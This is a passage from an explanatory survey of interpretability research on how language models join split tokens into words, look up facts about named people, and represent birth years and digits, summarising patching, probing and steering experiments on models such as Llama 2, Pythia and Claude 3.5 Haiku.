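Kaplan and colleagues next took words that have their own token, such as "cats", and split them at random into two to five pieces, such as ca|ts. They used a version of the logit lens that compares the last piece's vector with the input embeddings, and checked whether the closest match was the original word. In a second test, they misspelt the word by swapping, deleting or adding a letter, which usually makes the tokeniser split it. For instance, "develoment" becomes de|vel|oment.

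The lens cannot list words that have no token of their own, so for these Kaplan and colleagues used a method called Patchscopes. They wrote a new prompt asking the model to repeat a word twice, put the vector from the split word's last piece where that word would go, and checked whether the model wrote the whole split word.

| Words tested in Llama 2 7B | Example | Success at the best layers | Success in at least one layer |
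|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token words, split artificially | ca, ts | over 80% (layer 15) | 93.2% |
| Single-token words, misspelt | de, vel, oment | about 40% (around layer 15) | 66% |
| Words with no token of their own | un, h, appiness | 64% (layers 5 to 7) | 77.4% |

The last row suggests that "recoded" may be a better description than "erased". In the same model and at similar depths, Feucht and colleagues had trouble recovering the pieces from the last token's vector with linear probes, yet the model could write out all the pieces when given that vector alone. The information needed to spell the word was still there, but in a form that the probes couldn't read.

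The model never repeated the remaining 22.6% of the words correctly. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the inner lexicon may lack these words, though the vector may instead contain the word in a form that does not work as an input. Coverage depends on the kind of text. When they used the method to find new vocabulary entries, it worked for over 70% of the words they tried from English Wikipedia but only 16% of those from Arabic Wikipedia.

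The researchers also examined which parts of the model join the pieces. In layers 1 and 2, the last piece of a two-token word attends much more to the piece before it than a single-token word does to the token before it. In later layers, this attention drops by up to about 90%. The MLP layers then seem to supply the full word. When the researchers split words such as "eating" into eat|ing and removed the MLP outputs that matched the full word, the share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of MLP outputs at random had little effect.

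The same intervention damaged factual recall. Kaplan and colleagues asked Llama 2 for the capitals of countries whose names are single tokens. The model got 95% right with the names intact and 88% with each name split in two. Accuracy fell to 41% when the researchers also removed the MLP outputs that matched the country's name, which occurred in only about 5% of layers. Removing random MLP outputs instead reduced accuracy to 74%, so some of the loss is general damage, but most of it comes from losing the name. A model that fails to join the pieces of a subject's name can therefore fail on a fact that it recalls when the name is whole.

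### Two steps in the second layer

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to find where the model starts to join the pieces. They took 8,933 English words that are normally single tokens in Llama 2 and split each in two. For each split, they compared the vector at the last piece with the intact word's vector, both at layer 30. They call the cosine similarity of the two vectors "canonicity". A value near 1 means that the split word's vector points in almost the same direction as the intact word's.

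Models recover the intact word from some splits much better than from others. After ad|vanced, the model predicts much the same next words as after "advanced", such as "technology". After advance|d, it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". The model's top prediction matched the one for the intact word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

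Busigin and Pinter used this variation to separate the work of attention from that of the MLP layers. They built pairs of words that share one piece, where one split succeeds and the other fails:

- Po|or succeeds, with a canonicity of 0.91, and err|or fails, with 0.48. The last piece is the same, so any difference at its position must come from the first piece, through attention.
- Fo|lder succeeds, with 0.94, and fo|od fails, with 0.51. Here attention brings nearly the same information from the first piece, and the difference depends on how the model processes the last one.

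They then copied one component's output from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the late vector moved towards the successful word. With pairs like "poor" and "error", the attention output at layer 1 (the second layer, since Busigin and Pinter count from zero) closed 53% of the gap, more than any other component. With pairs like "folder" and "food", the same patch closed only 1%, while the MLP output at layer 1 closed 53%. Attention therefore brings a signal from the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the last piece.

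Attention also carries information between neighbouring words, so the researchers ran the same patch on pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". It closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. Most of the attention effect came from three heads, and it depended on what they copied from the first piece rather than on how strongly they attended to it. Their output pointed only slightly towards the full word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053, and the word itself appears after the MLP step.

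The patches also changed the model's predictions. Copying the attention output raised the share of top predictions that matched those for the successful word from 3.5% to 27.6%. The successful splits reached 60.4%, so one component at one layer does much of the joining, but not all.

In longer words, the middle pieces pass information along to the last piece. The vector at the last piece contained enough information to close 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6 for six-token words. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted all the middle positions of five-token words, canonicity at the last piece fell by up to 21%.

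Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested, but at depths that varied with how a model represents the order of tokens. Models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between two tokens, closed 80% of the gap within one to three layers for two-token words. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position, including GPT-2, took five to ten layers. Busigin and Pinter suspect that heads in these models first have to identify the previous token, though they did not test this. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) had already found structure in GPT-2's first attention layer that supports joining tokens. They studied the weights without running the model on any text.

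GPT-2 XL took until layer 17 to close 80% of the gap for four-token words. In the same model, Meng and colleagues had earlier found their strongest effect at the last subject token in layer 15. Part of that effect may have come from the model still assembling the name, rather than retrieving facts about it. This is only a possibility, because names made of several whole words may join faster than artificially split words.

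Busigin and Pinter also trained a probe to predict from early layers whether a split would succeed. They took the top and bottom fifths of cases by canonicity, computed each group's average vector at layer 2, and scored new words by their position on the line between the two averages. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words in sentences from Wikipedia. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5. With shuffled labels, the probe scored 0.49 to 0.52. Leaving out the middle 60% of cases makes the task easier, so the probe would probably do worse on a full range of words.

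It is also unclear whether the probe would work on "northeastern". Canonicity requires a single-token version of the word for comparison, so Busigin and Pinter could study only words that the tokeniser does not normally split. They acknowledge that their evidence does not cover rare words and proper names, for which joining probably matters most.

### Layer 1 or the middle of the network?

Kaplan and colleagues place detokenisation in the early to middle layers, with success on artificially split words peaking at layer 15. Busigin and Pinter place it at layer 1 of the same model. These results mostly measure different things. Patching shows where the model first combines the information that identifies the word, while the lens shows where the vector most resembles the word's input embedding. A vector can contain enough information to identify the word several layers before it resembles that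 embedding.

The two studies also agree more closely than their summaries suggest. Kaplan and colleagues found the extra attention between pieces in layers 1 and 2, the same layers where Busigin and Pinter found the signal moving. They also used splits of up to five pieces, which need more layers. The layer 1 result comes from two-token English words in Llama 2, and even there the largest single patch closed only about half of the gap.

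A model can also join the pieces of a word in stages. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, worked mainly with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a newer and larger model, and applied Patchscopes to parts of words. In the name L|ay|la, they could read "Lay" from the second piece at the first layer and "Layla" from the last piece at the fifth layer. They saw similar step-by-step merging in several languages, including Gujarati.

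*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that a word can be readable long after the model has used it. The researchers tested an extreme case, giving three models multiple-choice questions with every character as a separate token. They looked for the normal tokens inside the models, then removed each token's direction from the vectors at its characters, starting at different layers. Removing the directions from the early layers onwards sharply reduced accuracy, but starting later had little effect. In Llama 3.2 3B, only about a quarter of the tokens were readable in the early layers, yet removing them there caused most of the drop in accuracy. Many more became readable later, when the model no longer seemed to need them.

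The share of tokens that can be recovered is also a poor predictor of how well different models handle character-level input. Yang and colleagues recovered more tokens from Llama 3.2 3B (56% to 71% at its best layers) than from Qwen2.5 7B (51% to 55%), but Llama lost 31 to 36 percentage points of accuracy on character-level input, while Qwen lost only 2 to 9.

The studies disagree about what the MLP layers do. Kaplan and colleagues describe them as retrieving a stored word. Busigin and Pinter argue against this because the effect had no threshold. When they scaled the layer-1 MLP output from zero to its normal size, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. This is weak evidence against retrieval, because scaling a complete stored vector after lookup could change the result just as smoothly. Kaplan and colleagues also describe a "soft" lexicon, in which several stored vectors combine to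 form a word, and that is hard to distinguish from continuous composition. The ablations show that the MLP outputs are needed, but not whether the model looks words up or builds them.

### Letters inside a token

A token's vocabulary entry doesn't show the model how the token is spelt, but the model can still learn something about spelling in training. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) measured how much spelling information can be read from the vectors of 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

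They placed common English words of three to nine letters in a sentence that didn't mention spelling, such as 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence.' They then trained probes to predict properties of each word from the vectors at its own tokens, and tested them on words left out of training. Because some letters are easy to guess, they compared the probes with the best simple predictor based on the word's length and set of letters. For the last letter, that predictor was right 54.7% of the time, and the probes were 31.4 percentage points more accurate on average. In every model, the probes also beat the predictor for the first letter and the most frequent letter.

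About 70% of this advantage was already present in the token embeddings, before any layer had processed the word. Larger models did not reliably show a larger advantage. For word length, however, the probes did no better than the simple predictor at the word's tokens. When the prompt asked for the length and included three worked examples, the probes could read it at the position where the model answers, scoring 38 points above the baseline.

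Asking about a letter also increased the information that a linear probe could read at the answer position, mainly in the later layers, and the increase grew with model size. For the last letter, the probe could read less at the answer position than at the word itself in the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, but more in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. Acharya and colleagues could not tell whether the increase came from combining the word's pieces, from further computation, or from putting the same information into a form that the probe could read more easily.

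These results seem to conflict with token erasure, since a word's last letter might be expected to fade along with the identity of its last token. But Acharya and colleagues did not separate single-token words from split ones, and common short words usually have their own token. Their results could also come from the layer where a letter was easiest to read, including the embedding, where nothing has faded yet. And a test word could share its last token with a training word, so a probe might succeed by recognising a token whose last letter it had already learned.

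## Athletes and their sports: looking up a fact from a full name

Many people share the first name Michael or the surname Jordan. Neither token alone is enough to identify which sport Michael Jordan played, so a model has to look up the two together.

### Why adding the two names is not enough

Attention can bring information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where the simplest way for a model to combine the two is to add them. Addition is enough in Chughtai and colleagues' account of landmarks, because the subject and the relation each favour the right city along with some wrong ones. But a first name or surname on its own may not favour the right sport at all.

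Suppose each first name has a fixed score $f$ and each surname a fixed score $g$, and the model answers "basketball" if they add up to more than zero and "baseball" if they add up to less. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball. Now imagine two baseball players called Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The scores would have to satisfy

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_{\text{Michael}} + g_{\text{Jordan}} &> 0, \qquad & f_{\text{Tim}} + g_{\text{Duncan}} &> 0 \\
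f_{\text{Michael}} + g_{\text{Duncan}} &< 0, \qquad & f_{\text{Tim}} + g_{\text{Jordan}} &< 0
\end{aligned}
$$

Both rows contain the same four scores. Their total must be positive for the top row and negative for the bottom row, so no choice of scores works. Moving the cut-off away from zero doesn't help. Replacing the scores with vectors doesn't help either, because if a name's vector is just the sum of one vector per part, any linear read-out of the sport is still an additive rule.

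An additive rule can still do fairly well on real athletes, because few of them come in such sets of four and some names hint at a sport. But it can't store arbitrary facts. For that, the model needs a step that responds to the combination, such as a neuron with the output

$$\max(0,\; m + j - 1)$$

where $m$ is 1 if the first name is Michael and $j$ is 1 if the surname is Jordan, and both are otherwise 0. The output is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. MLP layers consist of units roughly like this one.

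### Cutting the model down to five layers

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to work out how a model performs this lookup, down to its individual neurons. They used Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model they found that could name the sports of many athletes. Each prompt gave one example, that Tiger Woods plays golf, and then a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

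From several thousand athletes, they kept 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Some of the correct answers may still have been lucky guesses, since picking one of three sports at random is right a third of the time, but the 50% requirement makes this less likely.

To find which components write the answer, the Google DeepMind team replaced each component's output at the final position with its output from a prompt about an athlete in another sport. They measured only the direct effect on the logits. A few components mattered, including several attention heads that mostly attended to the last token of the name. The strongest was head 20 in layer 16, counting layers from zero. The next five heads got much of their effect from what this head had already written at the last name token.

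The team could therefore replace everything from layer 16 onwards with one linear map, built from that head's weights and the unembedding rows for the three sports. When they applied the same map to earlier layers, it gave the correct sport for about 90% of the athletes by layer 6. It worked nearly as well when the model had received only the name. So the lookup doesn't depend on the question, which is what Geva and colleagues' account predicts.

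Removing attention from layer 2 onwards had only a small effect, but removing it from layer 0 or layer 1 destroyed the lookup. The first two layers gather the parts of the name, and the MLP layers after them look up the sport.

| What is left of the model | Correct sport |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% (by selection) |
| Linear map in place of everything from layer 16 | 98% |
| Also no context and no attention from layer 2, read at layer 15 | 94% |
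| The same, read at layer 6 | 85% |
| Also without the MLP in layer 1, read at layer 6 | 81% |

For athletes with two-token names, the team could also hold the attention weights in the first two layers constant. The input to layer 2 is then a vector for the first name plus a vector for the surname. This sum can't store arbitrary facts by itself, but MLP layers 2 to 6 turn it into a vector from which the linear map can read the sport. This "effective model" got the sport right for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

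### What the lookup is not

The effective model made it possible to test specific ideas about how the five layers work. The simplest was that many neurons each detect combinations of first name and surname and contribute directly to the answer. A neuron that responds to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also respond to Tim Jordan, but with many neurons covering different sets of athletes, the errors would largely cancel out. The Google DeepMind team called this single-step detokenisation and rejected it because three of its predictions failed:

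- The five layers should work independently, as if they were one. But cutting the connections between them clearly reduced performance, especially the connections from layer 2.
- The same neurons should matter for everything the model recalls about a person. For nine facts about Michael Jordan, removing a neuron had almost unrelated effects on different facts. The only moderate correlation was between two years, 1984 (when he joined the NBA) and 1992 (when he played in the Olympics).
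- The neurons that feed the read-out should detect the combination themselves. Most of that work turned out to happen in earlier neurons.

The measurement behind the last result uses the same reasoning as the four-name example. If $a$ is a neuron's average activation, its "non-linear excess" for Michael Jordan is

$$a(\text{Michael Jordan}) - a(\text{Michael + other}) - a(\text{other + Jordan}) + a(\text{other + other})$$

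This excess is zero for any additive rule and 1 for the neuron that detects "Michael" and "Jordan" together. The team calculated that a median of about 23% of the excess at the read-out came from neurons that both created it and fed the read-out directly. They are wary of relying on this figure because the calculation is complicated and involved many subjective choices.

In the other idea, "hash and lookup", early layers would give each full name an arbitrary code, unrelated to the codes of similar names, and later layers would map codes to sports. This would solve the four-name problem, because Michael Jordan's code would have nothing in common with Michael Duncan's. But if the early layers did nothing else, a probe should not be able to predict the sport from their outputs. A probe reached about 50% accuracy on new athletes from the summed name vectors alone, compared with 33% for guessing,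 and improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The early MLP layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, which pure hashing would not do.

A weaker version, partial hashing, may still be true. The team compared an MLP layer's average output for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan with its average output for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The two averages would be identical if the layer were additive. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as far apart as for unrelated, unknown names), most layers scored 0.6 to 0.7, while layers with randomly initialised weights scored 0.2 to 0.4. So training has made these layers better at breaking up additive structure. This result is compatible with partial hashing but also with many other mechanisms, and the team concedes that partial hashing is very hard to refute.

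The search did turn up one neuron with a recognisable role. It is in layer 5 and responds more to baseball players than to other athletes, with an AUROC of 0.89. Fixing it at its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which lowers the typical probability of the right answer from about 85% to 75%. Part of its function is to amplify information that earlier layers have already computed. It also responds to the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External Links", so it isn't specific to baseball.

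### The multi-token embedding

The team proposes that the model forms multi-token embeddings. The early layers seem to extend the embedding matrix, which covers only single tokens, to names of several tokens, so that the vector at "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan" represents the person. Linear maps can then extract his sport and other attributes from it. This goes further than joining the pieces of an ordinary word, since the vector has to contain facts about the person as well as identify the name.

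If this is the main job of the early layers, distant text should have little effect on them. To test this, the Google DeepMind team cut long passages down to the last five tokens and compared the vectors at the final token with those from the full text. The two sets of vectors were much more similar in early layers than in later ones, but not identical even there, so the early layers specialise only partly in nearby tokens.

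The Google DeepMind researchers stopped looking for a simpler mechanism inside the lookup partly because the task is pure memorisation. Knowing which team LeBron James plays for doesn't help predict which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. When general rules can solve a task, a network may have meaningful intermediate steps, such as detecting edges before recognising an object in a picture. Pure memorisation has no useful categories between the name and the answer. The researchers conclude that a neuron in a network that memorises may respond with strength 3 to LeBron James and 1 to Aaron Judge, and that the list of its responses may be the best description of it. The full lookup table would then be the only complete explanation.

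This argument is a good reason not to expect a neat circuit, but it rules out only useful intermediate categories. The lookup could still have structure in how neurons share the work. For example, each neuron could make a weak, independent guess, which the model combines with many others. The team raises this possibility but sees no efficient way to search through hypotheses of that kind. The probe's 50% score also shows that the task isn't pure memorisation. The experiments covered only 1,500 facts in about 50,000 neurons, so very different mechanisms could fit the results.

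The investigation does establish where the lookup happens in this model and what its inputs and outputs are. Later work supports the broad outline. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, repeated the approach with Gemma 2 2B and 9B and found a similar arrangement of early and late attention heads for basketball players, films, songs and cities. They did not repeat the reduction to a few MLP layers, so the evidence for that still comes from Pythia.

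Ferrando and colleagues also used a newer tool, the sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that learns to rewrite each internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers call these directions features, and many correspond to something a person can name. Anthropic found features for individual people, such as Rosalind Franklin, in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. These features respond to the person's name in many languages and to pictures of the person. We would expect this if models build a representation of the whole person, but it doesn't explain how the earlier layers produce that representation.

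### Known and unknown names

The athlete investigation kept only people whose sport the model could name. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model doesn't recognise a name. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball". When they put the same thing to the assistant as a question, its reply was an apology and a statement that it had no record of such a sports figure. For Michael Jordan, its answer was "Basketball".

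To trace the difference, Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement for the model's MLP layers out of 30 million features and calculated which features raised or lowered which others. They then tested the resulting diagram by changing features in the original model. The diagram has three main parts:

- "Can't answer" features promote an apology. They are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something.
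- "Unknown name" features also seem to be active by default when a name appears, and they strengthen the "can't answer" features.
- "Known entity" and "known answer" features suppress both of these groups. Features specific to Michael Jordan activate them, while nothing does so for Michael Batkin.

On this account, the model declines to answer unless recognising something stops it, so it doesn't need to detect that it lacks information about Batkin. Both questions contain the token "Michael", so the decision depends on the full name.

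The results of the interventions mostly matched the diagram. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features did not make it decline to answer about Jordan, and the interventions had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes.

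A model can also recognise a name without recalling the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The model had apparently recognised Karpathy's name, which was enough for it to give a wrong answer instead of declining.

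### How recognition affects recall

Lindsey and colleagues' method treats the model's attention as fixed, so it can't show whether recognizing a name changes which tokens the attention heads attend to. Ferrando and colleagues had already tested this in Gemma 2. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. At the last token of the name, they found one feature that responds mostly to known names and another that responds mostly to unknown ones, including the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

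Heads that extract attributes attended more to known names. Adding the "unknown" feature reduced that attention even for known names, and adding the "known" feature increased it. Recognition therefore influences whether the model retrieves a fact as well as whether it declines to answer. Something similar may happen in Pythia, where the layer 1 MLP, which the effective model can do without, seems to help the reading heads detect that a name belongs to an athlete.

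In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, adding the "unknown" feature made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, while adding the "known" feature made it decline slightly less often. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The additions were very large, about twice the length of the vectors themselves, so they are better evidence of what the features can do than of what they normally do.

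*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports stronger effects in both directions. Pushing the model's vectors away from familiarity made it refuse in about 98% of answers about well-known names, and pushing them towards familiarity reduced refusals for unfamiliar names to about 2%. But a direction that separates known from unknown names doesn't necessarily control the answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes one that distinguishes real from invented names perfectly but slightly favours making up an answer. When asked for the capital of the invented country Norlandia, the model was about to repeat "Nor", the start of the name, and the detection signal was too small a part of the vector to prevent it.

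It is also unclear whether declining is the default in other models. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and found nearly the reverse of the arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier layers build up a preference for answering, and later components push towards abstaining, often too weakly. On average, the models still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. But these questions had no definite answer or were missing information, and were not about unknown people, so the two results don't directly conflict.

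Whether a model invents an answer about an unknown name also depends on the type of fact requested. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four chat models on 15 relations with invented subjects. The models made up more answers for relations that a single linear map (plus a constant) describes well, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. The athlete experiments suggest a possible reason. Pythia's map for reading the sport scores every sport for any vector it receives, so one sport scores highest even when the lookup has found nothing.

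## Birth years: from an internal quantity to written digits

Years have a natural order, unlike cities or sports, so a model that gives Karl Popper's birth year as 1904 instead of 1902 is nearly right. A model could therefore hold a birth year as a quantity, a position on a scale where 1902 lies between 1901 and 1903. It could also hold the digits 1, 9, 0 and 2 separately. The distinction matters for years such as 1899 and 1900, which are adjacent on the scale but differ in three of their four digits. In either case, the model has to write the year using the tokens in its vocabulary.

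### A direction for birth years

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) looked for directions in a model's internal vectors along which people are ordered by birth year. They asked Llama 2 13B for the birth years of 1,000 well-known people. For each person, they recorded the model's answer and the vector at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers. They then used partial least squares regression to find the few directions that vary most closely with the answers.

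Seven directions, out of a possible 5,120, explained 91% of the variation in the years the model gave. The method found nothing when the researchers shuffled the years. It also worked for death years, populations, latitudes and longitudes, though much less well for elevations.

Although this regression explains 91% of the variation in birth years, its typical error is still 0.3 standard deviations, the square root of the remaining 9%. If the birth years had a standard deviation of 50 years, the error would be 15 years. These directions therefore give the rough period, and the exact year must come from something else, such as information in a form that the regression can't capture or computation in later layers.

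To test whether the model uses the directions, Heinzerling and Inui added a multiple of one direction to the vectors around the end of the name, in five neighbouring layers. They then asked for the birth year again. For Karl Popper, one direction gave these answers:

| Strength of the patch | −1.0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year the model wrote | 1880 | 1882 | 1902 | 1929 | 1957 | 1964 | 1968 | 2012 |

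This direction gave the most regular results of the six tried on Popper. Along another, a negative patch gave 1619 and a stronger negative patch gave 1888. For 100 people left out of the regression, the rank correlation between patch strength and year was 0.84, where 1 would mean that a stronger patch always gave a later year.

Rank correlation ignores the size of the steps, which were very uneven. Popper's year stayed at 1902 for small positive patches and then jumped to 1929. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that tokenisation and the frequency of certain numbers in the training text may cause such jumps, but they did not test this.

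The birth-year patches also shifted the model's answers about death years, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Some of this shift is expected, because people born later tend to die later. But patches for one property also shifted answers about properties with no such link. Across all properties, the average correlation in Llama 2 13B was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the others. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, the figures were 0.65 and 0.53. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model relies more on a general scale from small to large, which it then converts into a year or a population depending on the question. Comparing two models can't establish that, but the results do mean that a "birth-year direction" may encode more than birth years.

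A model can also use a birth year without writing it. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters questions such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi. They found a birth-year direction in the same way and shifted the second person's vector along it. This changed the yes-or-no answer more often than a shift in a random direction, but only in roughly the first half of the layers. The result suggests that models use the quantity to compare birth years as well as to produce digits. However, the researchers counted every changed answer, including any that changed in the wrong direction, so some of the effect could come from disrupting the model rather than changing the birth year it uses. One of the models, Qwen2.5 7B, got only 58% of the comparisons right with its best prompt.

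A straight line may also be too simple. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, fitted a curve to Llama 2 7B's vectors for songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. Because the curve bends through several dimensions, linear read-outs can roughly separate one decade from another as well as early from late. Modell then moved the vector at the end of a title towards the point on the curve for a chosen year, which made the model more likely to give a release date within two years of that year. The effect peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work, and had disappeared by layer 20 of 32. This fits the earlier finding that information about a subject leaves its last token in the middle layers.

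### Why a good prediction may not steer the answer

Llama 2 gives each digit its own token, so after "Karl Popper was born in 19" the next token is the digit for the decade. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, used this to test which probe directions affect the written answer. They gave Llama 2 7B 8,000 prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19", all about people born between 1900 and 1999, and took the vector at the last token of the name in layer 8. They summarised the output as an expected decade:

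$$\mathbb{E}[d] = \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \, P(d)$$

If the model gives "2" a probability of 0.7 and "3" a probability of 0.3, for example, the expected decade is 2.3.

The researchers tested a direction by swapping values between people, such as one born in the 1920s and one born in the 1980s. They measured how far each person's vector extends along the direction, then gave the first person's vector the second's value and left the rest of it unchanged. If the model reads the birth year from that direction, its expected decade should move from about 2 towards 8.

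They compared three ways of choosing the direction. Ordinary regression finds the direction that best predicts the true birth year. Ridge regression does the same but penalises large weights. The third method, distributed alignment search, trains the direction only to make the swaps work. In the table, always guessing the average year would give a prediction error of about 1. The swap error is the mean squared distance, in decades, from the second person's true decade.

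| Method | Prediction error, training names | Prediction error, new names | Swap error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | – | – | 13.7 |
| Ordinary regression | 0.05 | 0.38 | 13.7 |
| Ridge regression | 0.27 | 0.28 | 7.1 |
| Distributed alignment search | – | – | 6.4 |

Ordinary regression predicted the training names best, yet swapping along its direction did no more than leaving the vectors alone. Emneby and colleagues explain this by splitting the vectors into uncorrelated directions and looking at the weight that regression gives to each one:

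$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda / n}$$

Here $\mathrm{cov}$ is the direction's sample covariance with birth year, $\sigma^2$ is the direction's variance, $n$ is the number of prompts and $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty, which is zero in ordinary regression. Even a direction unrelated to birth year has a small covariance with it by chance. If the direction hardly varies, ordinary regression divides that small covariance by an even smaller variance.

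Suppose a useful direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 0.6, while a useless one has a variance of 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.00011. The variances and the first covariance are invented, but the chance covariance is typical for 8,000 prompts. Ordinary regression gives the useful direction a weight of 0.15 and the useless one a weight of 1.1. With Emneby and colleagues' penalty of 10,000, the weights become 0.11 and about 0.0001. When there are thousands of useless directions, ordinary regression can fit the training names closely even though the combined direction it finds has almost nothing to do with what the model uses.

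The real data look much like this. Of the 4,096 directions, 3,976 had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero. Emneby and colleagues also searched the 100 directions that ordinary regression weighted most heavily and found no combination that moved the output.

In Llama 2, a test on new names would have exposed the problem, because the prediction error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. That test isn't always enough, since in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, ordinary regression predicted well on unseen data but the direction it found had no effect on the output.

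Even the best direction gave only partial control. A swap error of 6.4 means the expected decade was still typically off by about two and a half decades. Some of this error may come from gaps in the model's knowledge, since the researchers compared its output with the second person's true decade, not with the model's own answer for that person. The expected decade can also mislead, because a model evenly split between "2" and "8" has an average of 5 even though it would never write "5". The experiment shows that a direction related to the whole year pushes the decade digit earlier or later, but it doesn't show that the direction determines which digit the model writes.

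### Digits on circles

A quantity is enough to choose the decade digit within a century, but the last digit is harder. Suppose the logit of each digit $d$ depends on the quantity $x$ through a straight line:

$$z_d = a_d x + b_d$$

Each digit can then have the highest logit in only one unbroken stretch of years. That works for the decade digit, because "2" needs the highest logit only from 1920 to 1929. As a last digit, though, "4" needs the highest logit in 1904, 1914 and 1924 and not in the years between, which is impossible if the logits are straight lines. After writing "192", a model could avoid this problem by subtracting 1920 from the quantity and choosing among the ten remaining years. But it would need to represent the quantity to within about half a year, and the probes recover it far less precisely.

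A circle solves the problem in another way. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained probes to place each digit $t$ at the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right)$$

so that 9 is next to 0 and the same point returns every ten steps. They trained on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000, using the vector at each number's last token, and tested on 200 others. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. When a probe placed the whole number on a single circle instead, it was right less than 1% of the time.

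The Llama result is more informative than the Mistral result because Llama 3 receives each number up to 999 as one token. Mistral receives the digits separately, so the probes may only be detecting digits already present in the input.

To test whether the model uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 sums such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle. Moving the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model wrote the exact number intended in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. An edit that treated the number as a single quantity succeeded less than 1% of the time. The digit circles therefore affect the output, but other information about the number survives the edit.

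Llama 3's mistakes also suggest that it represents numbers digit by digit. When it added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last one. When the correct sum was 833, it was more likely to write 633 or 823 than 834. Noise in a single quantity would mostly produce answers close to 833.

Llama 3 also seems to compute digits separately when it writes them together. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found mostly separate groups of MLP neurons for the hundreds, tens and units of a sum. Llama 3 writes the sum as a single token, so the tokeniser did not impose this division. For 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the units group's activity with its activity from a sum ending in 3, and the model wrote 573. Across their addition problems, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 33% to 68.5% of cases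 in the 8-billion-parameter model, depending on the digit, but in only 15% to 33.5% in the 70-billion-parameter model. None of these problems involved carrying, which would make the digits depend on each other.

Models represent a number's size as well as its digits. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) found that the logarithm of a number's size explained 55% to 63% of the variation in how models arrange numbers internally, while the number of digits explained 8% to 15%. However, the number of digits is a crude measure of digit structure, since it doesn't distinguish between four-digit years such as 1902 and 1929.

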